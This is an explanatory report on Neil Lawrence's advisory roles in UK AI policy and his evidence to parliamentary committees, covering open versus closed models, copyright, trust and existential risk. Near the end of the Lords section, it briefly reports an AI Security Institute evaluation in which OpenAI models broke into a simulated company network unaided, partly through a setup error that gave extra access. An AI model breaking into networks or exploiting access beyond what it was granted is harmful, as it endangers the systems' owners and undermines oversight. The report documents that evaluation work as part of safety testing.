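# Neil Lawrence's role in UK AI policy and evidence to Parliament

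## Lawrence's government roles and the UK bodies that advise on AI

Neil Lawrence is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and it underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lawrence has advised the British government on AI as a member of its AI Council, a committee of outside experts, and as interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). The government closed both in 2023. In evidence to three parliamentary committees between 2023 and 2026, Lawrence repeatedly complained that ministers hear too much from the companies that sell AI and too little from the people it is supposed to help.

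### Posts and interests

Lawrence's own biography records a degree in mechanical engineering, a spell as a field engineer on North Sea oil rigs and a Cambridge doctorate in 2000, followed by academic posts at Sheffield and Manchester. In 2016 he joined Amazon as its Director of Machine Learning, and for three years he worked on the Alexa voice assistant, the Prime Air drone project and the supply chain. He then returned to academia, and he now leads ai@cam, Cambridge's university-wide AI programme. His policy posts are these:

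- **AI Council** (the Council ran from 2019 to 2023): member.
- **CDEI advisory board** (until September 2023): interim chair. The government created the CDEI in 2018 to advise on the use of data and algorithms.
- **Department for Science, Innovation and Technology** (DSIT): in 2023 Lawrence convened and chaired a group that fed project ideas into the government's new AI taskforce. He later lists membership of the department's Responsible AI panel.
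- **Competition and Markets Authority** (CMA), the regulator that polices mergers and monopolies: independent adviser.
- **National AI commission of the MHRA**, the medicines and medical devices regulator: commissioner, and chair of its Technology Working Group.

He also sat on working groups of the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, and helped to convene its multidisciplinary DELVE group on Covid-19. The biography gives no dates for the CMA, MHRA or Responsible AI posts. In September 2026 it still described the MHRA and Responsible AI posts in the present tense, though DSIT no longer existed by then.

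Lawrence's two main posts overlapped. In June 2023 he wrote to the Secretary of State to warn against simplistic accounts of the threat from AI, and he signed the letter both as interim chair of the CDEI and as a member of the AI Council. The letter gives his own views, while the Council's papers give the position of a committee on which he had one seat.

Lawrence has several interests that could affect his advice. He holds a chair named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and worked for Amazon for three years. He is also co-founder and chief scientist of a start-up, Trent AI, as he told MPs when he introduced himself in April 2026. His ties to Google and Amazon should, if anything, make him gentle with large technology companies. He has not been, so they seem unlikely to have biased his evidence. The start-up is a greater concern. He told the same MPs that government should push the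 biggest firms back a little and leave space for small and medium-sized ones, and Trent AI is presumably one of those. This does not make his argument wrong, but his own company might gain from the policy. He also asked the MPs to support the CMA, a body he has advised.

### What the AI Council did

The AI Council had no statutory basis and could only give advice. According to the UK government's *AI Council* page, Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the company CogX, chaired it, and its members sat as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. The list of 19 names includes people from DeepMind, BT, Mastercard and the AI company Faculty, the head of the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), a former government chief scientific adviser, and professors from several universities.

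The Council's remit was to keep industry, academia and government talking to each other, to advise the Office for AI (the government unit for AI policy, which also served as the Council's secretariat), and to look out for new AI technologies. It focused mainly on public understanding of AI, skills, and safe and lawful ways of sharing data. The work on public understanding included tackling "negative perceptions" of AI, so the Council partly promoted the technology it advised on.

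The Council's main product was the AI Roadmap of January 2021, an independent report with recommendations for government strategy, to which Lawrence contributed. He later told peers that he had "agitated actively" for one recommendation, pathfinder projects with sponsors at the most senior levels of government. He said the idea came from industry, where he had found that machine learning projects needed executives' understanding to make progress. The Council also published a survey of the AI sector with the Turing Institute and a study of legal mechanisms for looking after data with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

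The government's National AI Strategy followed in September 2021. Ministers later credited the Council with a key role in that strategy and in the AI Regulation White Paper of March 2023, which proposed to leave AI mostly to existing regulators. The size of that role is difficult to judge, because the credit comes from the notice that closed the Council, and such notices tend to be generous with praise.

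### Evidence to select committees

Parliament gives an expert a slower and more public way to reach ministers. A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that chooses a subject, questions witnesses, publishes the transcripts and reports to its House. It can recommend a policy but cannot decide one. Lawrence has appeared before three:

- **12 September 2023, House of Lords.** The Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) was the opening hearing of an inquiry into the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce and process language. Beside Lawrence sat Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Turing Institute, and Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI. Lawrence said he was speaking independently and not for Cambridge.
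- **24 June 2025, House of Commons.** The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025) put Lawrence beside Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who works on technology and regulation, and Galina Andreeva of Edinburgh, who works on credit. The Treasury Committee wanted the views of experts from outside the finance sector.
- **14 April 2026, House of Commons.** The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) heard Lawrence with Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton and another former member of the AI Council. It was the first session of a new inquiry, and its chair began by asking about the global AI race, a framing that Lawrence (2026), in *AI Policy's Missing Half*, was still turning over two weeks later.

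UK Parliament's index has four transcripts under Lawrence's name, but the extra one, from January 2026, appears to be the Treasury session reissued.

The Treasury inquiry gives an idea of how long this route takes. According to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025), the inquiry began in February 2025, the committee reported on 20 January 2026 and the official responses came on 16 April 2026, almost ten months after Lawrence spoke. *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the MPs found the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury were exposing the public to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what AI would do. The three institutions had to respond to the report but did not have to agree with it.

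### How both advisory bodies ended

When Lawrence sat down before the Lords in September 2023, the AI Council was already gone, and the CDEI board closed that same month.

The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. The UK government's closing notice, *AI Council* (2023), published on 7 July, gave two reasons. Members' fixed terms of up to three years were ending, and DSIT, created that February, wanted a wider group of expert advisers covering more than AI, which it invited the outgoing members to join. In October, an MP asked why the Council had gone and whether any of its members sat on the new AI taskforce. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the minister, Scully (2023), repeated the point about terms and the invitation to the wider group, but named no member who had moved to the taskforce.

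The argument from fixed terms is weak on its own, because the government could have appointed new people when the terms expired. The wish for a different kind of advice explains more, and ministers had given some warning of it in March, when the White Paper promised to review the Council's role.

The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that DSIT had disbanded the eight-member CDEI board without a public announcement. The department marked the board's web page as closed without alerting subscribers. Lawrence, the interim chair, told the outlet that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand, and that he had "strong suspicions" about the decision. Another member, speaking anonymously, recalled hearing at short notice, around August, that the board would be wound up. The two accounts are consistent if officials informed the board without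 consulting its chair. DSIT gave the same explanation as it had for the Council, that the appointments were for fixed terms and that it had a broader group of experts to draw on.

By then the CDEI had been losing influence for years. A former senior official told The Record that its founders had expected it to leave government and gain a statutory footing, but that ministers lost interest as the centre went through four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. In 2023 the government absorbed it into DSIT instead. One of its most mature projects was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a format in which public bodies can disclose the algorithmic tools they use in decisions about people. The anonymous board member said central government had not widely adopted it.

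A pool of experts whom officials could call when a project needed advice replaced both bodies. The CDEI board had kept minutes, and its members had come through the standard public appointments process. The anonymous member thought that this, together with the members' mix of backgrounds, had helped to give the centre its independence. A standing committee can also raise subjects that no minister has asked about, whereas experts in a pool advise only when asked.

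### Did official advisers miss language models?

On 13 June 2023, eight days before the AI Council's last meeting, the Tony Blair Institute think tank published *A New National Purpose*, a joint report by Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. Blair and Hague (2023) recommended dissolving the Council and having the new Foundation Model Taskforce report directly to the prime minister.

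They argued that the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, was the key advance in the field, and that official advisory channels had not noticed it or its use in language models until ChatGPT made headlines. They said the most recent AI strategies of the government, the Turing Institute and the University of Cambridge barely mentioned such models. In their view, British institutions had long treated neural networks as unfashionable, so the experts they supplied often had the wrong expertise. They also argued that real knowledge of cutting-edge AI was now concentrated in a few companies, and that government should turn to a new generation of researchers. In a more harshly worded online summary, *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, the report's drafters wrote that the advisory mechanisms had "completely missed" the breakthroughs.

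The report may have helped bring about the Council's end, but the promised review was already three months old, and eight days would be very quick for Whitehall to act on a report.

Whether the charge is fair depends on dates. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. OpenAI released GPT-3, which showed how far the approach could go, in 2020, and ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December 2022 the Council sent the science minister a memo calling for a national plan on large language models. That was quick, and about six months before Blair and Hague's report, but the memo still came weeks after ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what advisers had noticed beforehand.

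Lawrence's evidence to the Lords suggests a slightly earlier date. On 12 September 2023 he referred to "way back to September, when I first attempted to give advice on this area", which must mean September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT. He said he had advised working with Canada and the other members of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This is his own recollection, given in passing, and he did not say whom he had approached. He mentioned "this area" in the middle of an answer about the taskforce and defence, so he may have meant something narrower than language models. Even if he did mean language models, his account shows only that a member of the Council tried to raise the matter five years after the transformer and two after GPT-3, not that the Council did.

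The criticism mostly holds, since horizon scanning was in the Council's remit and no documents have come to light showing that it spotted language models early. In the Council's defence, none of its three focus areas involved tracking frontier research, which suggests that ministers set it up for another purpose. Also in its defence, if Lawrence's memory is right, some of its advice had no effect, which is a different failing from giving advice late.

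Blair and Hague's remedy is more open to doubt than their diagnosis. The people who best understood the new models largely worked for, or invested in, the firms that would gain from government attention. Hogarth, who took over the taskforce in 2023, had been an active investor in AI companies. He told the Lords that he had reviewed every holding with DSIT's most senior official and was selling those that conflicted with the job.

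Lawrence told the Treasury Committee in 2025 that government needed "honest brokers", advisers who set out the range of expert opinion, but was getting "issue advocates", who argue for one answer. He credited the distinction to a book by Claire Craig, who had sat with him on the AI Council. He added that women's voices had been prominent in official AI advice four or five years earlier but had since almost vanished, replaced by men from technology companies and start-ups. His description of the earlier period holds for the Council, where nine of the 19 listed members were women. His claim that women had almost vanished since then looks overstated, at least for 2023, when two of the five members of the taskforce's advisory board whom Hogarth named to the Lords were women.

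### From the taskforce to the centre of government

The body that Blair and Hague wanted to strengthen has outlasted the advisory committees, though its name has changed several times. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. By early September it had a budget of £100 million and was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Lawrence supported the idea of such a team but questioned its focus on security.

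AISI has become good enough at testing advanced models that companies give it early access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted that AISI was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models. But testing models is different from advising ministers on AI, and Hall told MPs in April 2026 that, with the AI Council gone, "there is no independent advice" going into government as far as she could see. She may have overstated this, since Lawrence, who was sitting next to her, lists a seat on a DSIT panel. Still, a panel inside a department is more limited than the AI Council, which had a public membership and its own roadmap.

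Three months later, in July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT. Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* reported that the decision prompted an urgent question in the Lords about the funding and strategy for AI and science. On 24 July the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to Hogarth's taskforce. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, chairs the new Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. He had resigned as science minister days earlier. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet.

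The Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and the spread of AI through public services. It sits in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which has also taken over responsibility for AISI. In 2023, Blair and Hague asked for AI expertise close to the prime minister, and this arrangement goes further than they asked. The announcement mentions no standing committee of outside experts.

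## The 2023 evidence to the Lords on large language models

The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of Lawrence's session with the Lords, begins with the chair, Baroness Stowell, narrowing the subject to how language models would develop over the next three years and whether the White Paper's plan to rely on existing regulators could cope with them. Lawrence appeared with Hogarth of the taskforce, Innes of the Turing Institute and Brooks, whose company, Stability AI, publishes models for others to build on. Stowell asked Lawrence first to explain what a large language model is, and much of his later evidence follows from his answer.

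### The human analogue machine

Lawrence said he was uncomfortable with the term "artificial intelligence". To him it recalls a time when researchers hoped to build intelligence from first principles, by writing down rules of logic and grammar. Machine learning is closer to trial and error, and its results depend on the data. But both approaches run on digital computers, which people know to be strictly logical, so people expect a language model to be right the way a calculator is. He said it will make mistakes, and that these come from its data, which is text that people wrote.

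Lawrence calls a large language model a "human analogue machine". An analogue computer represents one system by another that behaves in a similar way. His example was the MONIAC in the Science Museum, which the economist Bill Phillips built in 1949. Water flowing through it represents money flowing through the British economy, and an operator can change the tax rate and watch the tanks fill. In his account, a language model similarly has internal quantities that correspond to the way people think.

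The comparison explains well why a fluent answer can be false, but it is less good at explaining what goes on inside the model. Phillips chose each pipe and valve to match a relationship that economists already believed in, whereas a language model's internal quantities come out of training, and researchers have to find out whether they resemble human thought. Lawrence also said that "all we have created" is something that can reconstruct human language and conversation, and then, moments later, that we have built a simulation of the human mind. The second claim is much stronger, because a simulation of the mind ought to be able to do much more than talk.

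Hogarth objected to the narrower claim almost at once. He called it a bit of a trap to think of language models as useful only for language, since researchers had already got them to operate software tools and applied them to proteins.

If Lawrence meant that language models can only give back what people have already said, later results in mathematics show that he was wrong. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program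 that checks every step by fixed logical rules, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. These problems had defeated human mathematicians for decades, so the models had no finished proof to reconstruct.

His point about reliability has held up better. Mathematicians accept these results only because people or a proof checker went through the argument. Lean, one such proof checker, is the kind of strictly logical machine that people mistake a language model for. In fairness to Lawrence, developers now train models on human writing and also by rewarding correct answers, so the systems of 2026 are less purely an analogue of human text than those he was describing.

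### Trust

Lord Hall asked whether "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, can be fixed or are inherent. Lawrence, keeping to the role of honest broker, said the question was still unsettled.

He was more willing to predict what would happen to the internet. He said that in 2006 it was a land of information with lakes of misinformation that people could avoid, and that it was turning into a sea of misinformation with islands of information. Wikipedia was his example of an island. Most people now rely on it, though critics had expected it to be the end of encyclopaedias and of truth. They rely on it because dedicated editors spend time on it and work within agreed processes. Lawrence calls this a sociotechnical approach, one that treats the technology together with the people and institutions around it.

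He then turned to Onora O'Neill, a philosopher and member of the Lords, whose 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, criticised the spread of audits, targets and other formal checks as a remedy for mistrust. Lawrence took the lectures to show that process cannot replace trust, and told peers that everyone was wrongly assuming AI was an exception. He told them he was wearing the jacket of his dead brother, a lawyer, because he wanted his brother with him that day. "A large language model can never say that to you," he said. A model can produce the sentence, but it has no brother and no reputation to lose if the sentence is false, whereas Lawrence's evidence rested on his work and standing. He concluded that models should help people make consequential decisions rather than replace them.

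Brooks disagreed. He said that regulators certify doctors and lawyers as reliable to a minimum level, not as infallible. Language models could meet such a standard too, once there were good ways to measure their reliability, which did not exist in 2023.

Lawrence's own example, Wikipedia, also counts against him. Most readers don't know who wrote the page they are reading, and many editors use pseudonyms. Readers trust the site largely because of its procedures, such as requiring sources and letting others correct mistakes. So procedures can create much of the trust, at least when people care about applying them.

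Lawrence had the stronger argument on accountability, because process doesn't provide someone to answer for a mistake. A certified doctor is still responsible for their errors, whereas responsibility for a language model's errors could fall on the developer, the company that adapted the model or the business that offered it to customers. The Communications and Digital Committee later heard from BT's Zoë Webster, who feared that BT would have to answer for faults in a model without knowing what data had gone into it. In its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), the committee asked ministers to refer the whole question of liability to the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales.

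Lawrence expected writers and publishers to deal with unreliable text by declaring that they stood by what they published, even when a computer had helped with it. Many people were calling for watermarks, signals in AI output that allow others to recognise it. He thought this was a mistake, because people are unlikely to mark their work in a way that devalues it. Brooks, by contrast, said that Stability AI already tagged some of its output and was hours from joining voluntary White House commitments that included tagging.

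Some governments have since made labelling compulsory. China has required it for AI-generated content since September 2025. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) obliges providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The Act set a start date of August 2026, though in late 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market. Britain still has no general AI law. Lawrence was thinking about what people would do voluntarily, and he underestimated how far legislators would go. But Article 50 also contains his alternative, because anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

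### Who controls the models

Lawrence brought a 3D print of a clay tablet from the Mesopotamian city of Nippur to explain his worry about power. The tablet records the corn yields of several owners, and he compared it to an Excel spreadsheet. He said that accountants invented writing, that poets came later, and that computers were still at the accountants' stage. Software engineers, in his account, were the modern scribes, organised like a guild and with an "incredible amount of power over Governments". He said language models might open computing to everyone else, and asked how a car parts manufacturer in Rotherham, or the NHS, would get access to them. In his bad scenario, such users miss out while hostile groups get access, such as the Russian organisation that spread false material around the US election.

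"Scribes" may be the wrong word for the people Lawrence had in mind. Innes told the same hearing that language models can write code, a skill then in short supply. If models do the scribes' work, power moves from individual programmers to the companies that own the models. Most of the rest of Lawrence's evidence was about those companies.

He thought the outcome would depend on two choices. One was between open and closed models. The developer of an open model publishes the trained system so that others can run and alter it, while the owner of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and customers send it requests. Lawrence recalled that open-source software had allowed Google to compete with Microsoft, and said large firms now wanted closed systems to avoid the same disruption. He saw a serious danger of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed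 to restrain. But he also gave weight to the security case. He compared it to the early internet debate over making strong security widely available, which worried defence officials but was essential for online commerce.

The other choice was how companies make their money. Advertising had rewarded earlier systems for holding people's attention, and Lawrence blamed it for echo chambers that nobody had planned. He thought subscriptions would give a company more reason to care about what its users wanted in the longer term. This seems right, but a company can also keep subscribers by flattering them, and people who cannot pay are left with the version that carries advertisements. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT, so the same product now has both business models.

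Hogarth made the fullest case against open release, after listing the faults of closed models. Outsiders do not know what data went into OpenAI's GPT-4, he said, and a company with the leading model can use its income to stay ahead. But openness was often a business strategy, as when Google developed Android to catch up with Apple. More importantly, open release was irreversible. The owner of a closed model can more or less switch it off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Criminals had already adapted open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. Hogarth also pointed out that biologists do not publish everything about making viruses more dangerous.

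Brooks, whose company depended on open release, conceded that a release cannot be undone, but said that safeguards can be applied at several stages. Developers can adjust a model before release, the makers of a chatbot can filter requests and answers, and social media platforms can detect harmful content before it spreads. Open models also let a hospital inspect what it is using and keep patients' data in-house. He also admitted that responsibility becomes unclear when one company trains a model, another alters it and a third builds the product.

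His layers of protection work best against careless users. Someone who wants to do harm can download the model, remove the safeguards and avoid chatbot filters and platforms entirely. Google DeepMind made much the same point to the committee in writing, though it sells closed models and so has its own interest in the matter. This may be an acceptable risk for ordinary models. The objection is much stronger when a model could help with a serious cyber or biological attack, and Brooks himself accepted that the most powerful models might need to pass a government-backed evaluation before release.

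Lawrence returned to the subject near the end of the session. He said Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, believed the United States could stay secure only by backing its large technology companies. Lawrence answered that if those companies are in control, "we effectively have autocracy by the back door". He argued that even if Schmidt were right about security, a democracy would have to look for another solution.

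This is an overstatement if taken literally, because courts, regulators and elected governments can still overrule a company. It makes more sense as a warning that officials may become too dependent on a few suppliers to overrule them. Openness does not guarantee democratic control either. Brooks had told peers that the most powerful open language model at the time, released the week before, was made by Abu Dhabi's government. Abu Dhabi is a monarchy, and the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies.

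### Reading and copying

Lawrence told Baroness Fraser that copyright law rests on a distinction between reading and copying, under which he may read anything but may not copy it. He said that with language models this distinction is "absolutely in tatters". A model takes in a text much as a reader does, but it can then serve millions of people in competition with the author. Copyright arrived with the printing press, and he thought the new technology required an equally large change.

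He was drawing on a paper by his colleague Sylvie Delacroix, which also raises the human right of access to culture. She had presented the idea in the Natural History Museum, where children enter free. Lawrence asked what it would mean if companies restricted access to models that had absorbed the whole of human culture, without paying the people who created that culture. Part of his answer was data intermediaries, which he had promoted for some time. These organisations manage data on behalf of the people who supplied it and can bargain over its use. The national data strategy might have advanced them, but he had seen nothing from it for two years and feared it had stalled.

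Later witnesses disputed the idea that the law no longer had a firm basis. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property specialist at Brunel University, told the committee that UK law already covers storing a work electronically, and that the exceptions for temporary copies are too narrow to help developers. She also thought it misleading to compare a model to a person with a book, because developers train models for commercial purposes. Brunel University's *HoL Communications and Digital Committee* lists among her main arguments that the law should depend on why someone copies, not on the technical details. Microsoft disagreed, arguing that everyone has a right to read and learn from published works and may use technology to do it. Brooks said that US fair use doctrine protected training, and that his company had received about 165 million requests from creators to leave images out and was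 honouring them in future training.

Bosher's argument is stronger on the law as it stood. Developers copy works when they collect training data, whatever the finished model contains, so the old distinction still applies to that step. It is harder to apply to the model itself. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court ruled that the company's image model was not an infringing copy because it does not store the pictures it learned from. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain, so the court did not decide whether training infringes copyright.

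Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, told the committee that nobody can trace a sentence from a model back to a handful of sources. A data intermediary therefore couldn't charge for each use of an author's work, but it could still negotiate a price for letting developers train on a whole collection.

### The committee's report

The committee heard 41 witnesses and published its report on 2 February 2024. The report cites Lawrence four times, all from his answer about hype and reality. It uses his belief that governments had a rare moment of "steerage", his comparison with Google and Microsoft, his warning about regulatory capture and his observation that mass deployment can have unforeseen social effects. It leaves out his human analogue machine, his argument about trust and his remarks on copyright. The report separately cites two AI Council papers written while he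 was a member.

The Communications and Digital Committee slightly changed the meaning of Lawrence's warning about regulatory capture by placing it between two others. One was from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that complained of "speculative claims of AI risk", and the other was from the Open Markets Institute, which dismissed "far-off, improbable risks". The committee left out that Lawrence, in the same sentence as his warning, had called the security concerns serious and important. It also left out his view that advertising was behind the harm done by social media.

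The committee's conclusions were nonetheless close to his on power. It found the danger of regulatory capture "real and growing" and called for outsiders to challenge official AI policy. It said ministers should make competition an explicit aim, without favouring either open or closed models. It thought banning open models would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work, but it saw a credible security risk in their spread and wanted the AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking them after release. The committee thus accepted part of what Hogarth and Brooks had each argued for.

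The committee was closer to Bosher than to Lawrence on copyright. It accepted that applying the law to language models was complex, but said the principles were clear and it was unfair for technology firms to profit from creators' work without permission or payment. It said the government could not "sit on its hands" for a decade while the courts decided, and that ministers should prepare to legislate if voluntary talks between the two industries had not succeeded by spring 2024. The committee did not take up data intermediaries, but it asked the government to help create large licensed collections of data.

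The full House of Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024, after a general election had removed the government it was written for (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

The committee treated catastrophic risk separately from human extinction. It used the threshold for catastrophe in the government's National Risk Register, more than about 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, and considered three main ways one could happen: a biological or chemical attack, destructive cyber tools, and the failure of a model that runs critical infrastructure. It judged such a disaster unlikely within three years but did not rule one out. It was more troubled by the lack of agreed warning signs, which Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed. The committee asked the AI Safety Institute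 to work them out and called for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models, with powers to halt a release.

Those three years end in February 2027. No disaster on that scale has happened, but the jump in capability that the committee would not rule out has, at least for cyber attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the renamed AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No human helped them, but the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

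## Lawrence on existential risk, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Security Institute

In a letter dated 6 June 2023, three months before he sat beside Hogarth in the Lords, Lawrence wrote to Chloe Smith, then the Technology Secretary, about the growing alarm over AI as a threat to humanity. He was objecting to a change of direction that was already well under way. A week before the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The day after it, the government announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

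### The letter to Chloe Smith

Lawrence (2023) made the argument in five steps:

1. Every new technology has dangers, and Britain already had a community of researchers from different disciplines working on those of AI. He had helped to build it through the AI Council, the CDEI and a research fellowship.
2. The public debate had taken a worrying turn, towards existential threats, when it should have stayed on how technology could serve citizens better.
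3. Practical measures against known risks already existed. He named two Bills then before Parliament, one on online safety and the other on digital markets, competition and consumers, as well as data intermediaries and the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.
4. The priority should be to strengthen existing regulators, as the White Paper proposed, while watching for new problems.
5. He welcomed debate about improving those plans, but ministers should not let themselves be drawn into "simplistic narratives around existential threats".

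All four measures deal with harms already visible in 2023. The Online Safety Bill made platforms responsible for tackling illegal content and protecting children, and the markets Bill allowed the CMA to set rules of conduct for the most powerful technology firms. The other two measures covered control over personal data and the state's own use of algorithms. Both Bills have since become law.

Lawrence did not deny that AI could threaten humanity, and he gave no argument about how likely that was. His case depends on the unstated assumption that ministers have limited attention, so time spent on extinction is lost to everything else. This is plausible, but one of his own examples, the transparency standard, counts against it. Another member of the CDEI board told The Record they were surprised and disappointed that the White Paper did not promote the standard. The White Paper came out two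 months before the statement on extinction, so ministers were neglecting the standard for some other reason.

The third step also has a gap, because none of the four measures would reveal whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a dangerous virus. Lawrence's fourth step leaves room for this, since a government that watches for new problems needs somebody able to spot them. He told the Lords that an "observatory" was very important and that it was unfortunate it had been left out of the conversation. According to a note in the transcript, he meant the central coordination layer proposed in the White Paper. So he wanted government to keep watch, and he disagreed with the Taskforce mostly about what it should look at and who should be in it.

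### Artificial general intelligence

Hogarth had written in the FT's magazine in 2023 that the world should slow down the race to "God-like AI". He was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to match or outdo people at almost any intellectual task. Lawrence told The Record that September that this was "a misleading framing". He said that even someone who accepts the idea of AGI has to decide what regulators and governments should do about it now.

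That is a good question to put to anyone who warns of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the framing is misleading. Someone who expects AGI within a few years will want different things done now than someone who expects it in fifty years or never. Hogarth also had an answer, which was to hire researchers who could test the most advanced models for the government. That may not have been the best use of the money, but it was the kind of practical proposal Lawrence was asking for.

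The anonymous CDEI board member said that the Taskforce took safety to mean generative AI and longer-term threats to national security, which it had "yet to really define", whereas the CDEI was concerned with tools that public bodies were already using every day.

Other academics shared the complaint. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), said that the focus on frontier AI and existential risk meant ignoring an exceptional body of research on ethics, regulation and safety. But Mittelstadt wanted "hard regulation", whereas Lawrence supported the White Paper, which proposed no new AI law. Lawrence was therefore among the critics of the existential risk debate whose views were closer to government policy.

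### What Lawrence told the Lords about the Taskforce

On 12 September 2023, a peer asked Lawrence how the Taskforce differed from the AI Council, apart from the money. He said he was "very supportive of these approaches", then set out several reservations.

The main one concerned absorptive capacity, a management research term for how well an organisation takes in outside ideas. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, he described two approaches. Amazon puts its machine learning specialists close to the teams that own a problem, because otherwise the specialists build things that do not work. The alternative is a separate central group, which absorbs deep technical knowledge much faster but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation.

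Because the Taskforce was a central group, Lawrence thought its success would depend on choosing projects that connected it to everyone else. The group he had chaired for DSIT had suggested some. One was to work with teams such as the call centres that handle the public's dealings with government, so that Taskforce staff would learn what problems people had. He remarked that the problems in *Yes Minister*, a 1980s television comedy about Whitehall, had changed very little in 43 years.

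He accepted that security was a live issue but wondered why the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. The Pentagon had just created its own generative AI task force, purely for defence. He said his DSIT group had produced no defence project because such ideas are hard to get from outside the defence community.

Lawrence brought up Canada for the same reason. He argued that the United States can and always will ignore either Britain or Canada alone, but that the two together would be extremely powerful in this field because Canada had invested in deep expertise. The British government's actions partly matched his advice. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who helped to found deep learning, was already on the Taskforce's advisory board, and Britain signed an agreement with Canada on the science of AI safety in May 2024, a month after signing one with the United States.

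Later in the session, Lawrence described the Taskforce's £100 million as spread over five years. That is £20 million a year, about 0.3% of the roughly £7 billion spent annually by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. He was nervous about so much attention going to so small a sum when, he said, the challenge was to rethink many of the country's institutions. He had noticed how little the media said about what existing investments were doing. His examples were a £30 million hub for trustworthy autonomous systems, run mainly from Southampton, and a new £30 million hub for responsible AI. He credited both to groundwork by the AI Council and UKRI.

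He also admitted he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth talked about a lack of expertise in government. He said he had worked with government for seven years and was himself at the frontier of the technology.

The budget comparison is weaker than it looks, since UKRI funds every subject from astronomy to history and spends only a small part of its money on AI. It also doesn't show whether £100 million was the right amount for testing models. But it is fair as a complaint about publicity, because the £100 million taskforce was in the news and a £30 million research hub, not so different in size, was not.

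### Hogarth's case for the Taskforce

Hogarth had made most of his case before Lawrence spoke about the Taskforce. He said the private companies building the most advanced models were also the ones checking whether those models were safe. He thought their efforts were sincere. OpenAI, for instance, had published a long document on its safety testing when it released GPT-4. But he did not want the country to rely on companies "marking their own homework" with a technology this powerful.

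Hogarth expected AI to become much more powerful. He told peers that the computing power used for a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, and might grow as much as a million-fold again in the next ten. Investment in companies trying to build super-intelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion. He considered language models underhyped because people do not naturally think in exponentials. More computing power does not by itself make a model dangerous, but he argued that it had kept producing abilities that surprised people, and that a government that waited to see them would respond too late.

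Baroness Harding pressed Hogarth on the same point Lawrence had raised. She said that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth replied that the board included a practising GP, as well as the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. He said he was 11 weeks into the job and had put security first because the possible harm was large. Work on the benefits of AI would follow, and he called this "just a sequencing challenge". To show that security affects ordinary people, he cited the WannaCry attack, which cost the NHS £90 million and disrupted more than 80 of its trusts.

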